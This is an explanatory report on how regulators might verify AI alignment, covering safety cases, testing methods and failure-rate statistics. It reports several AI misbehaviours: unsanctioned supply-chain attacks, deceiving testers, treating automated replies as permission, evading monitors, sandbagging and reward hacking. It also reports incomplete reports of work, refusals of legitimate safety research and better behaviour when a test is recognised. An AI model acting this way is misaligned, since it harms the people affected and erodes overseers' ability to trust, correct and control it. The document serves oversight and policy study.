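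In October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, including Jasmine Wang, who had co-led its safety cases program. In their open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni say they acted within the company's norms and that the dismissals have made former colleagues afraid to speak. This is only their account, but it shows why a regulator might want to protect the people who write a safety case as well as those who review it.

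### System cards, risk reports and OpenAI's guidelines

Developers already publish much of the material a safety case needs. A system card describes a model and the tests the company ran on it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 concludes that "the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment is low". The card also includes unfavorable results. When tested as an agent without its production safeguards, the model refused malicious requests less often than any other model in the comparison. In a safety case, the company would have to identify which claim this result weakens and explain why the conclusion still holds.

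For its misalignment rating, the card refers readers to Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, which is much closer to a safety case. It defines its terms, sets out eight numbered claims, and lists limitations, including that models may recognize tests more often than Anthropic believes. The report uses all three kinds of argument. One claim is that the models are unlikely to have "strong covert capabilities". Another is that they are very unlikely to have severe misalignment that affects their behavior generally and that Anthropic doesn't know about. The report rates catastrophic harm from such misalignment, if it existed, as only "somewhat likely to be mitigated", which means the safety argument depends heavily on the claim that it is very unlikely to exist.

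Anthropic supports that claim with its experience of earlier models, experiments in which it deliberately trained models badly, a review of the training process, and an assessment of the current models' alignment. None of these is conclusive, and according to the report, two of them show only that such misalignment is "somewhat unlikely". Together they can justify more confidence than any one alone, but only if they don't share a flaw. If earlier models had also recognized tests and behaved well in them, Anthropic's past experience and its current assessment could both be misleading.

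The report also contains a review by Claude, which may catch errors but can't count as independent evidence about whether Claude models are trustworthy. METR also reviewed the misalignment section. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) describes METR's review as relatively lightweight and based solely on the report.

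OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, dated 28 September 2026, proposes starting the argument earlier, by requiring developers to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star", because new abilities make AI models harder to assess than aircraft or reactors.

On alignment, the guidelines recommend checking training data for tasks that reward cheating, penalizing models that exploit the test environment, and tracking how often models recognize tests, with limits that block further progress, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. They also call for tamper-proof records of what agents did. Several senior leaders, including the heads of research and safety and the chief scientist, would review the safety case, and each could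 veto the training run. The leaders responsible for the run would answer for the case in their performance reviews, as IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* reports.

This answers some of the engineers' criticism. The case covers development, named people own the risk, and the guidelines call for a record of dissent and remaining risk. But everyone with a veto works for OpenAI. Mowshowitz would add the board and members of the technical staff, and would count attempted misconduct as an incident even if something stopped it. He thinks the full list would be a big improvement but still not an adequate case for a sufficiently advanced system.

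The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) says the company now uses safety cases and requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and then to outside customers. It also acknowledges that the company "cannot yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm" during research, which shows how weak the third kind of argument still is.

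### What a regulator would still lack

The HSE could keep an oil platform closed by refusing its safety case. Neither the American laws in force nor the EU's Code gives an official that power over an AI model. Altman and Brockman propose that companies show they have adequate safeguards each time a model is about to pass a capability threshold. According to InfoCom, they do not specify who would enforce this or what role governments would play.

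A regulator would also need a common scale for risk. Anthropic's "low" is the company's own rating, and another developer could use the same word for a risk a hundred times greater. The law could set a numerical limit or define what kind of argument is enough for a given use. Without either, differences between two companies' ratings would mostly reflect how each company uses the words.

Someone reading a summary of the evidence can check whether the conclusion follows from the results, but not whether the company left out failed runs or searched the right logs. OpenAI's proposed thresholds would rely partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. InfoCom reports that the company's published figures come from its internal code, so outsiders can't verify them. To check the evidence, a regulator would need the underlying records and staff who can rerun some of the tests.

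Finally, someone must decide when a safety case has expired. The Opus 5.5 card relies on a risk report from the month before the model's release. That may be reasonable if the new model resembles the old ones in the ways that matter, but the regulator would need a list of which claims the company had rechecked and which it had carried over. Even with all of this, an official reviewing Elder's case would face the same weakness in the argument as its developer, which is that good behavior in tests may not be evidence of good behavior at work.

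## What alignment tests measure and what they have found

A law that required an alignment test would first have to define what a model should be aligned to. The main candidates are the developer's published specification, the user's instructions and the law. These usually require the same behavior, but when they conflict, whether a model passes depends on which one the test uses.

### Aligned to what?

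*Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) says developers have mostly trained models to follow users' instructions, serve the developer's interests and avoid certain harms. The paper proposes aligning models with the law as well. For instance, an agent marketing a product would avoid claims that would be fraudulent if a person made them, whether or not the fraud statute applies to software.

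A seller might tell an agent to write that a clinical trial has proved a food supplement works, when nobody has run a trial. Consumer law forbids the claim. The developer's specification might require the agent to comply or to refuse, depending on whether it ranks a customer's instructions above honesty toward the public. An agent that refused would fail a test of obedience but pass a test of legality.

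If a statute measured alignment against the developer's specification, the company would set its own test, as it does with its framework under SB 53. If it used the user's instructions, a model could score well by helping a fraudster. The law has the advantage of being public and made by people whom voters can replace, and centuries of decided cases show how to apply a general rule to an odd situation. Kolt and colleagues limit this argument to democracies governed by the rule of law, and China's list of 31 risks, which begins with socialist core values, shows why. They also treat the law as a "lower bound", since a chatbot can flatter someone into a terrible decision without breaking any law.

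Testers who use the law as the target still have to decide which law applies. Advertising a prescription drug truthfully to the public is legal in the United States and illegal in the European Union, and an agent on a server in Virginia might write such an advertisement for a client in Berlin. The paper lists possible ways to decide, including by the location of the servers, the developer, the user or the people affected. Some offenses also depend on intent, which is hard to establish for a model.

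SB 53 and the RAISE Act cover the risk that a model engages in conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human committed it. But neither law sets a test for such conduct, and few existing evaluations measure whether an agent obeys the law while carrying out a task.

A legislature could avoid much of the argument by starting with conduct that all three targets normally forbid, such as breaking into a stranger's computer, exceeding the permissions a user has given, or lying to the user about what work was done. Most of the tests described below check for this conduct.

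### Five ways to test a model

An alignment test has to establish whether a model will misbehave when it has the opportunity. AISI, Britain's AI Security Institute, describes this as a much harder scientific problem than capability testing, which shows what a model can do.

In the simplest method, a tester writes a scenario that gives the model an incentive to misbehave, runs the model through it many times, and counts how often it misbehaves. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which covers the company's flagship model, released on 3 September, includes several such tests. One gives the model a hard hacking exercise with a forbidden shortcut available, and another gives it a broken search tool. A broken tool lets a tester see whether a model reports that it couldn't search or makes up an answer.

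Scripted scenarios are cheap and easy to repeat, so they work well for comparing two versions of a model. But they cover only the situations someone thought to write, and a developer that trains on similar situations can get a better score without changing how the model behaves elsewhere. A regulator would need to know whether each test was constructed after training, and how it relates to training and to any known incidents. OpenAI revised the card six days after publishing it to clarify which tests it had constructed after training, and how the test with the shortcut related to training and to the Hugging Face incident.

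A long agent task gives the model more freedom. The tester builds a simulated workplace with files, accounts and tools, sets a goal that takes many steps, and reviews the record of what the model did. This can reveal misconduct that develops gradually, which a short scenario would miss. It also produces far more text than people can read, so testers often use software to find the suspicious parts. If the simulation is not fully isolated, the model's misconduct can affect the outside world. AISI has disclosed that during one of its routine hacking tests, agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organizations.

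*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* describes how AISI used simulated work to test whether four frontier models would sabotage safety research if an AI company used them as coding assistants. AISI found no confirmed sabotage, but two Claude models, Sonnet 4.5 and a preview of Opus 4.5, frequently refused to take part. A refusal isn't sabotage, but it is hard to score because testers can't see how the model would have done the work, and refusing legitimate safety research is also a failure to follow instructions.

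In automated auditing, one model tests another. With Petri, an open-source tool that Anthropic released in October 2025, a researcher writes a sentence or two about what to look for. An auditor model then plays the user and makes up the responses of any tools, and a judge model scores the conversation for qualities such as deception. Anthropic's first trial ran 111 of these instructions on 14 models, which would have taken people far longer.

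An AI judge can make mistakes that no person notices, especially if it comes from the same developer as the model it is judging. When Anthropic tested OpenAI's models in 2025, its own Claude models did much of the summarizing and scoring, which Anthropic acknowledged could bias the results. Anthropic also ran most of the tests through a text-based setup that may have put OpenAI's reasoning models at a disadvantage.

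A blind audit tests whether auditors can find a hidden flaw in a model. One team trains the model to have the flaw, and other teams look for it without knowing what it is. In an Anthropic experiment published in March 2025, the flaw was a secret aim of pleasing the software that scored the model's answers during training. The three teams that could examine the model's weights and training data found the flaw, but a fourth team that could only talk to the model did not. The experiment is good evidence for giving auditors deep access, though a flaw that researchers plant may be easier to find than one that develops by accident.

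AISI ran a similar contest on sandbagging and evaluated ten methods of detecting it, with less encouraging results. The auditors couldn't reliably tell the sandbagging models from honest ones, partly because a model can imitate a weaker model convincingly. Briefly training a suspect model on the task brought out its full ability, but it sometimes improved honest models too, so an improvement didn't prove that the model had been holding back.

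The fifth method is interpretability. Researchers might record the activity inside the network while the model reads honest and dishonest statements, then train a small detector, called a probe, to tell the two apart. The probe then scores how closely the network's activity on new text resembles its activity on the dishonest examples. It can detect dishonesty that doesn't show in what the model writes, but only if the training examples resemble that kind of dishonesty. A probe trained on obvious lies may miss a misleading omission. This method requires access to the weights, so an outside tester can't use it without the developer's cooperation.

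### What testers found in GPT-6 Astra

AISI tested GPT-6 Astra before its public release, in simulations where it could do no real damage. OpenAI's cyber classifiers, which normally block hacking, were switched off. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), in 29.2% of runs the model completed an out-of-scope supply-chain attack, which reaches its victims through software they rely on. The older GPT-5.6 Sol did this in 6.3% of runs, and GPT-5.5 never did.

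These figures count completed attacks, so they reflect both a model's willingness to attack and its skill. The results would have been the same if Astra and Sol had both attempted attacks in 40% of runs, with Astra succeeding in 73% of its attempts and Sol in about 16%. GPT-5.5's zero could reflect restraint or a lack of ability. AISI also found that Astra carried out other unsanctioned attack activity more often than the older models, including deceiving simulated developers. This makes it less likely that skill explains the whole difference, but a regulator would want attempts and successes counted separately.

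Astra often asked for permission before attacking, which the older models never did. It received an automated reply to use its best judgment, and sometimes treated this as approval even after noting in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. A tester could reasonably score asking for permission as an improvement and the attack as a failure. Even after AISI rewrote the instructions to limit the scope to the listed local systems, Astra occasionally completed an attack.

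OpenAI's tests gave a much better picture of the same model. The table compares Astra with Sol.

| Test | Tester | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Took a forbidden shortcut in a hard hacking exercise | OpenAI | 55.4% | 0% |
| Followed harmful instructions from outside agents on a message board | OpenAI | 52% | 0% |
| Misbehaved in realistic work settings | OpenAI | Baseline | A half to a third of Sol's rate |
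| Higher-severity flags on internal coding tasks | OpenAI | Baseline | About half of Sol's rate |
| Completed an out-of-scope supply-chain attack | AISI | 6.3% | 29.2% |

The coding result comes from a simulation using more than 54,000 internal tasks for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Of the five results, it is probably the best guide to behavior in everyday use, because OpenAI didn't design the tasks to tempt the model into misbehaving. The improvement is much smaller than in the first two rows.

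One explanation is that OpenAI fixed the failures it knew about and made less progress on the rest. Both zeros are on tests that resemble the July incident, in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face and exchanged messages on an unsanctioned board. Another is that obvious violations are easier to eliminate than the ambiguous ones that come up in ordinary work. Either way, the zeros are poor evidence about untested situations. OpenAI acknowledges in the revised card that observing no failures doesn't establish reliability across settings. AISI, which found its failure by building on past incidents, says that spotting new kinds of failure remains an open problem.

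The *GPT-6.2 System Card*, OpenAI's newest, published on 17 November 2026, shows that GPT-6.2 Astra performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. Mowshowitz, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, argues that similar scores mean OpenAI is falling behind on alignment, because he expects the tests to become more misleading as models improve. His argument depends on how often a model detects that it is being tested.

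### When a model recognizes the test

Evaluation awareness can make a model look much safer than it is. For example, a model might behave perfectly when it thinks it is being tested and misbehave 10% of the time otherwise. If it recognizes 80% of tests, testers will see it misbehave in 2% of runs. If it mistakes 5% of real work for a test, customers will see it misbehave in 9.5% of their runs.

Now suppose the developer trains the model further and the rate in tests falls from 2% to 0.2%. The model may have become ten times better behaved, or its behavior may be unchanged and it now recognizes 98% of tests instead of 80%. The developer can't tell which from the test results alone.

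Apollo Research and OpenAI ran into this problem in 2025, when they trained two OpenAI models to stop taking covert actions, such as withholding important information. They taught the models written principles against deception and had them reason about those principles before acting. According to *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025), the rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini. But a few serious failures remained. The researchers also found evidence that models were less likely to act covertly when they recognized a test, and cautioned that the models may have become better at this, so some of the drop may have come from test recognition.

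Awareness can also make a model look worse. A model that thinks it is in a simulation may attack freely because it believes nobody can get hurt. AISI calls simulation awareness the main limitation of its Astra results and says only that the model might "possibly" behave the same way outside a simulation.

Developers mostly measure evaluation awareness by reading a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers. OpenAI counts how often a model engages in what the company calls metagaming, which is reasoning about how someone will grade, reward or monitor it. It separately counts oversight gaming, in which the model acts on that reasoning in a way that undermines the test. On the company's measures, GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra. Mowshowitz concludes that future Astra models will always recognize tests unless OpenAI changes course.

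That goes beyond the evidence, since a model might mention its suspicions more often without having more of them. Undercounting is more worrying. Astra is less likely than Sol to write down incriminating information and better able to control what its chain of thought contains, so it could write down fewer suspicions while having more of them.

Developers have tried several countermeasures:

- **More realistic tests.** OpenAI's simulation with Codex tasks removes one clue, because the requests come from real work. Others are hard to remove. In an experiment that AISI published in April 2026, an agent in a sealed test environment worked out which organization was running it, inferred the identity of a human operator and reconstructed part of the institute's research history. AISI had already taken steps to hide this information.
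- **Suppressing recognition inside the model.** In 2025 Anthropic identified patterns of internal activity in Claude Sonnet 4.5 that were associated with recognizing a test, and weakened them. The model then misbehaved more in some tests. This is some of the most direct evidence that awareness hides misconduct, but weakening the patterns may disturb other parts of the model's reasoning, so the higher rate isn't a reliable estimate of behavior in real use.
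- **Monitoring real work.** OpenAI now runs misalignment monitoring on all external use of Astra that involves tools. A model can't dismiss real work as a test if it really is work, but the monitor may find the problem only after the harm has started. When OpenAI instructed Astra to evade its internal monitors during certain sabotage tasks, the model sometimes succeeded.

None of these has restored confidence in a clean result. Apollo also tested Astra, and the publication Transformer reports that Apollo did not consider the low rates of misbehavior substantial evidence of alignment, because the model was so aware of being tested. A failed test is usually more informative than a passed one, since a model behaving well only for the test would have passed.

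### The decision to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but shelved it in September. This is the clearest public example of alignment tests deciding whether a company releases a frontier model.

Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that GPT-6.1 Astra "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authorized scope or on telling users what it had done (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). However, the model had become less likely to slack off when a task became difficult. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* describes a trade-off between making a model more persistent and keeping it from doing things it has no permission to do.

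OpenAI made the decision without an order from any regulator. It had already begun using such tests as a condition for its own work. After the Hugging Face incident, it had introduced alignment evaluations that could block Astra models from broader internal use as coding agents. A developer can therefore operate something like an alignment prerequisite, at least when it chooses the tests and the pass mark.

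Outsiders could verify little beyond the fact that the October release didn't happen. For the reason, they had to rely on Jain's explanation. GPT-6.1 did worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations, but The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* notes that the original Wall Street Journal report didn't name them. Without the scores and the pass mark, outsiders couldn't tell whether the model had narrowly missed or failed badly, or whether OpenAI would have made the same choice under more commercial pressure.

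OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, nearly two months after it scrapped GPT-6.1, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). GPT-6.1 had fallen short in several areas, including honest reporting to users, and GPT-6.2 still omits known obstacles more often than GPT-6 did. GPT-6.2 may be much better than GPT-6.1 and well above OpenAI's standard. But an outsider would need to see that standard and GPT-6.1's results on the same test to rule out that OpenAI had lowered it.

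### Whether one score could be enough

A single alignment score would make it easy for a legislature to set a minimum that every model must meet. One possible candidate is the rate of reward hacking, in which a model exploits gaps in the scoring to get a high mark without doing the task. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models, measured this rate across 25 scenarios. It ranged from 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often*.

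A gap that large probably reflects a real difference between the models on these scenarios. But the model with the best score also omits obstacles from its reports more often than its predecessor did. Reward hacking is only one of 17 indicators that Gray Swan tracks, and combining them would require deciding how much each one matters.

The choice of weights can reverse the ranking. Suppose one model cheats on 1% of tasks and exceeds its permissions on 20%, while another cheats on 10% and exceeds its permissions on 2%. If the two failures count equally, the average failure rate is 10.5% for the first model and 6% for the second, so the second looks better. If cheating counts nine times as much, the rates are 2.9% and 9.2%, and the first looks better. Under any choice of weights, good results on something minor can also offset dangerous conduct.

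Separate limits for each kind of misconduct would avoid this, much as China's standard stops a chatbot from making up for bad answers by refusing more questions. Each limit would still have to specify the scenario, the tools, the wording of the instructions and which safeguards were on. AISI measured its 29.2% result with Astra's cyber classifiers off and under one set of instructions. A developer that turned the classifiers on and listed the permitted systems could truthfully report a lower number for the same model.

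## How much testing it takes to show that failures are rare

A limit on each kind of misconduct is useful only if testers run enough tests to tell whether a model exceeds it. A model that misbehaves once in 200 runs has about a 60% chance of getting through 100 runs without a failure.

### From clean runs to a failure rate

Suppose a model misbehaves with probability *p* on each run, and the runs are independent. The chance of *n* clean runs is (1 − *p*)^*n*. When *p* is small, this falls to 5% once *n* × *p* reaches about 3. So after *n* clean runs, we can say with 95% confidence that *p* is below about 3/*n*. If *p* were higher, a test of *n* runs would produce at least one failure more than 95% of the time.

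After 3,000 runs without a failure, a tester can claim a failure rate below 0.1%. Claiming a rate below one in a million takes about 3 million such runs. A single failure in *n* runs raises the upper bound on the failure rate to about 4.7/*n*, so a tester who sees one needs roughly 4,700 runs in total to claim a rate below 0.1%.

Whether 0.1% is low enough depends on how much people use the model. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) note in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that deployed language models process billions of queries a day. The table uses one billion queries a day for a chatbot and two million tasks a day for Elder, the invented coding agent from the discussion of safety cases.

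| Clean test runs | Failure rate they support | Elder: failures still possible per day | Chatbot: failures still possible per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | Below 1 in 1,000 | 2,000 | 1 million |
| 30,000 | Below 1 in 10,000 | 200 | 100,000 |
| 3 million | Below 1 in a million | 2 | 1,000 |

These are upper limits. The true numbers could be much lower, but 3,000 clean runs give a developer no statistical evidence that they are.

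A large company can afford to test three million short answers. Three million long agent tasks would cost $15 million at an assumed $5 each, and someone would still have to check the results. A checker that misses a fifth of the failures raises the upper bound on the failure rate by a quarter, to 3/(0.8*n*). A checker that wrongly flags 1 in 1,000 good runs gives people 3,000 false alarms to review across three million runs.

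The runs also have to be independent and resemble real use. A tester who runs 30 scenarios 100 times each has 3,000 runs but has tested only 30 situations. Even if the model behaves well in all 30, it could still misbehave in nearly 10% of the situations customers will create.

### When the model recognizes the test

Evaluation awareness reduces the number of informative runs. Suppose a model recognizes a share *q* of the *n* runs as tests and always behaves well in those. Only the other *n*(1 − *q*) runs are informative, so the bound becomes 3/(*n*(1 − *q*)). If *q* is 0.9, then 3,000 clean runs include about 300 informative ones and bound the failure rate at 1%. At that rate, Elder could be exceeding its permissions in up to 20,000 tasks a day.

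To get back to 0.1%, the tester would need 30,000 runs, or 300,000 if the model recognized 99% of tests. If it recognized all of them, no number of runs would be enough.

The tester also has to estimate *q*, and a model may not write down every suspicion it has. A tester who thinks the model recognizes half the tests would report a bound of 0.2% after 3,000 clean runs. If the model recognizes 95% of them, the runs support a bound of only 2%. A regulator could ask for the bound under several values of *q* to show how much the conclusion depends on this estimate.

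Even the corrected bound covers only situations like those the model failed to recognize as tests. These may be routine tasks, such as updating a software library. A task with an administrator's password in plain sight gives the model a clearer opportunity to misbehave, but it also looks more like a test. The 300 informative runs might include few such tasks, so a tester should count informative runs separately for each kind of situation.

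### Pass marks and repeated attempts

A different problem with a pass mark is that a model below it can pass by luck. Suppose a law requires 90% acceptable answers on 1,000 independent questions, the same mark and sample size as in China's standard. A model whose true rate is 89% will average 890 acceptable answers, with a standard deviation of about 10. It needs 900, one standard deviation above its average, so it will pass about one time in six. If the developer may make five fresh attempts, the chance of at least one pass is about 60%.

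A good model can also fail by chance, and one with a true rate of 91% would do so about one time in eight. A longer test makes both errors less likely. With 10,000 questions, the 89% model would pass less than once in 1,000 attempts.

A law shouldn't ban retests, because a failure may be bad luck or the developer may have fixed the fault. If the model hasn't changed, the examiner can add the results together. Five attempts then become one test of 5,000 questions, which the 89% model would pass only about 1% of the time.

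To stop developers from reporting only their best attempts, the law would have to make them register every test before running it. This should include tests of saved intermediate versions. If a developer tests 20 nearly identical versions and each has a one-in-six chance of passing, there is a 97% chance that at least one passes.

If the developer has changed the model, the count should start again because the old results come from a different model. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) write in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that a repair can introduce a new fault, and the only way they see to gain confidence that it hasn't is to run the repaired program for a long time without a failure. If Elder fails on run 2,900 of 3,000, its developer can't retrain it and then complete only the last 100 runs. But restarting the count also gives a developer a reason to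 make a trivial change to erase a bad result. The examiner should keep the earlier failures on file and set them aside only if the developer can explain why the change should have removed the cause.

### Keeping the test out of training

A developer that knows a test's questions can train the model on them. Suppose a model answers 80% of new questions acceptably, and its developer has trained it to answer half of the test questions perfectly. The model will score 90% on the test and pass.

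Someone other than the developer therefore needs to hold the questions and draw a new sample for each attempt. After a failed attempt, the examiner could report scores by subject without revealing the questions. If a failure is dangerous enough that the developer needs to see the details, the examiner can release the question and retire it.

Keeping the exact wording of test questions secret isn't enough, because a model could do very well on one version of a question and badly on another that means the same thing. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) had an AI model write 25 ordinary rewordings of each of 309 harmful requests. The rewordings changed the estimated chance of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. For a request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the most effective rewording raised the chance that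 the model Phi-4 would comply from about one in a million to 19%.

The test should include several wordings of each question, some written after training ended. A much higher score on the older wordings would suggest that the developer had trained on them, either deliberately or by accident when collecting text from the internet. To check, the examiner would need access to the training data, and the law would have to require the developer to keep it.

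### What engineers learned from aircraft and reactors

Engineers who write software for dangerous machines have also faced these limits. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a 10-hour mission. Testers would have to run one copy for an average of 1.14 million years to see a single failure, or 10,000 copies for an average of 114 years.

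Fixing faults as they are found doesn't shorten the testing enough. In one experimental program, the failure rate fell from 98% of inputs after the first repair to less than 0.1% after the sixth. Butler and Finelli extended the trend and calculated that the program would need 23 repairs to reach the target. Finding the last of those faults would take about 340,000 years. AI developers have one advantage in that they can run many thousands of copies of a model at once, often faster than real time.

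Littlewood and Strigini showed that if you start with no other knowledge, *t* hours without a failure give you only a 50% chance of another *t* hours without one. More generally, the chance of getting through the next *s* hours is *t*/(*t* + *s*). If we count runs instead of hours, 3,000 clean tests would give Elder a 0.15% chance of completing its first day's two million tasks without a breach.

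Concluding much more than this requires other evidence, and Littlewood and Strigini found limits to each kind they considered. A company's record with earlier products helps, but if ten out of ten succeeded, the expected chance that the next will succeed is only 11/12, or about 92%. Even that assumes the new product is like the old ones, and there is no accepted measure of similarity for software. A proof applies to a formal description of a program, which may leave out something important about the world. Improving a product in small steps, and running each version long enough to build a record, works only if the effect of each change is easy to understand, and the effect of retraining a large model rarely is. Littlewood and Strigini concluded that all this evidence together justifies somewhat more confidence than testing alone, but not enough for the most demanding targets.

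Regulators adapted to these limits. British nuclear guidelines of the time did not let anyone assume that safety-critical software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands, so a plant that needed better protection also needed a separate safety system. Littlewood and Strigini write that the one-in-a-billion target for airliners excluded software faults. Aviation authorities judged software by how carefully its makers had developed and checked it, because they didn't trust the available estimates of its failure rate. According to *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021), safety standards impose stricter development rules as the risk rises. Aviation is therefore a weak precedent for a law requiring AI developers to prove a tiny failure rate.

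*The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (2014), a British defense research overview, says it is highly unlikely that any standard will make reliability statistics compulsory, because these statistics don't suit every program. It still recommends using them where they are suitable, since they can reveal ways to reduce risk.

Elder's developer could borrow two of these methods. One is to add a separate monitor. Without one, showing that breaches happen less than once in a million tasks takes 3 million clean runs. With a monitor, the developer could use 3,000 clean runs to show that Elder attempts a breach less than once in 1,000 tasks, then stage 3,000 breaches to show that the monitor misses fewer than 1 in 1,000. If the two kinds of failure are independent, the combined rate is less than one in a million. But Littlewood and Strigini cite experiments in which separately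 written programs tended to fail on the same difficult inputs. If Elder's real breaches are subtler than the staged ones and the monitor misses 10% of them, the combined rate could be as high as 1 in 10,000.

The developer could also release Elder in stages. Starting with 1% of customers' work would provide 20,000 real tasks a day, or 30,000 in a day and a half. If none contains a breach, that supports a rate below 1 in 10,000 for those customers. Because the tasks are real, Elder can't have behaved well by correctly recognizing a test. Supporting a rate below one in a million would take 150 days. For the result to apply to later customers, they have to resemble the early ones, because reliability depends on who is using a system and how. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026) applies the same idea to AI. The main drawback is that someone may get hurt before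 the developer learns of a failure, so staged release is suitable only where the possible harm is limited.

### Forecasting failures from fewer runs

Recent research tries to estimate the risk of rare failures before they happen. Jones and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, measured how likely each test query was to produce a bad answer, even if it hadn't yet done so. They then used the pattern among the ten riskiest queries to predict how risky the worst query in a much larger set would be.

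Forecasts about misuse that used 900 queries to predict the worst of 90,000 came within a factor of ten of the true risk 86% of the time. Across all the sample sizes in the main comparison, the figure was 72%. The method underestimated the risk about a third of the time. Forecasts of misaligned choices, such as seeking power, used multiple-choice questions, which may not predict what a model does when it acts freely.

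The method's forecasts of rare failures were tested over at most a thousandfold increase in the number of queries. Going from 1,000 test queries to a billion real ones is a millionfold increase. The method also assumes that the test queries resemble real ones, which may not hold if attackers adapt.

Angell and colleagues tested Meta's Llama-3.1-8B on 313 requests. When they made each request once, the model gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of them. When they made each request 10,000 times, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them.

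Angell and colleagues estimated such rates with fewer attempts by altering the model's internal activity to make harmful answers more common, then correcting for the change. For example, if the original model gives a harmful answer once in 100,000 tries and the altered one once in 100, then 1,000 tries with the altered model will produce about ten harmful answers. Each is 1,000 times less likely in the original, so the tester counts it as 0.001 failures. The ten add up to 0.01 failures in 1,000 tries, or one in 100,000. In practice, the researchers could estimate rates of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples, while ordinary sampling needs 10 to 20 times as many. The method requires access to the model's weights and relies on an AI judge, which can make mistakes.

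*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) estimated the probability of events as rare as one in a billion. Ordinary sampling would need about 100 billion runs to measure such a rate with a standard error of 10%. The paper's method retrains a copy of the model to make the event more likely, then corrects the estimate for that change. For a group of events with probabilities between one in 100 million and one in 10 million, about 1,100 samples were enough to get within a factor of ten 95% of the time, compared with 92 million for ordinary sampling. Including retraining, the method used on average over 800 times less computation.

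But most of these events were the appearance of a particular word or word fragment in a text of at most 50 such units, and both models were tiny by current standards. When the event was three words in any order, the saving fell to a factor of 11 at most, and for the more common combinations the method was less efficient than ordinary sampling. It can also completely miss one of the ways an event can happen, even when its own diagnostics show no problem. This matters more for an agent, which may take thousands of steps and misbehave in ways nobody has listed.

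Neither sampling method solves the problem of evaluation awareness. Both estimate what a model does with a given prompt, so if the prompt looks like a test, they estimate precisely how the model behaves in tests. A regulator could use these methods to identify models that need more scrutiny, but a low estimated failure rate wouldn't be enough to approve a model.

### Passing a dangerous model or blocking a safe one

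Any threshold will sometimes pass a dangerous model and sometimes block a safe one. Butler and Finelli describe how testers control the chances of both errors by choosing the size of the test and how many failures to allow. For Elder, suppose a model is dangerous if it exceeds its permissions once in 1,000 tasks and safe if it does so once in 10,000.

| Test runs | Failures allowed | Dangerous model passes | Safe model fails |
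|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 0 | 5% | 26% |
| 3,000 | 1 | 20% | 4% |
| 3,000 | 2 | 42% | 0.4% |
| 10,000 | 3 | 1% | 2% |

With 3,000 runs, a regulator can reduce the chance of failing a safe model only by increasing the chance of passing a dangerous one, and vice versa. More runs reduce both but cost more. A cheaper arrangement is to start with 3,000 runs and allow no failures, then let a developer whose model fails add 7,000 more, with a limit of three failures in all 10,000. A safe model would then fail the test less than 2% of the time, and a dangerous one would pass about 6% of the time. This works because failures from the first round still count.

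Evaluation awareness makes these tests less reliable. If the models recognize 90% of tests, the strictest test in the table passes the dangerous model 74% of the time, and the test with 10,000 runs, which looked best, passes it 98% of the time. A legislature that didn't account for this when setting its threshold would wrongly believe its rule was cautious.

The right threshold depends on how much more harm comes from releasing a dangerous model than from blocking a safe one. Suppose 10 of every 100 models that developers submit are dangerous, and testers can prevent models from recognizing that they are being tested. Allowing one failure in 3,000 runs instead of none would let through about 1.5 more dangerous models and block about 20 fewer safe ones. The stricter rule is therefore better if releasing a dangerous model does more than about 13 times as much harm as blocking a safe one. That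 is likely if the developer plans to publish the weights. It is less clear if the model stays on the developer's servers, starts with a few customers and can do only limited damage before someone withdraws it.

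## What auditors check, who pays them and who licenses them

How much a test result or safety case can be trusted depends on who checks it. A compliance audit checks whether a developer followed the law and its own framework. Many professional auditors could learn to do this, because the work is mostly comparing records with written requirements. An adequacy assessment judges whether the framework and safeguards are good enough. It needs people who could have designed the tests, and few of them work outside the AI companies.

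### Passing one check and failing the other

Suppose the developer of Elder, the invented coding agent, promises in its framework to run 3,000 simulated tasks before each release, have two engineers read every suspicious log, and hold the release back if Elder exceeds its permissions even once. The developer completes the runs and log reviews and finds no breach. A compliance auditor would count the runs, interview the engineers, read a sample of the logs and report that the developer kept its promises.

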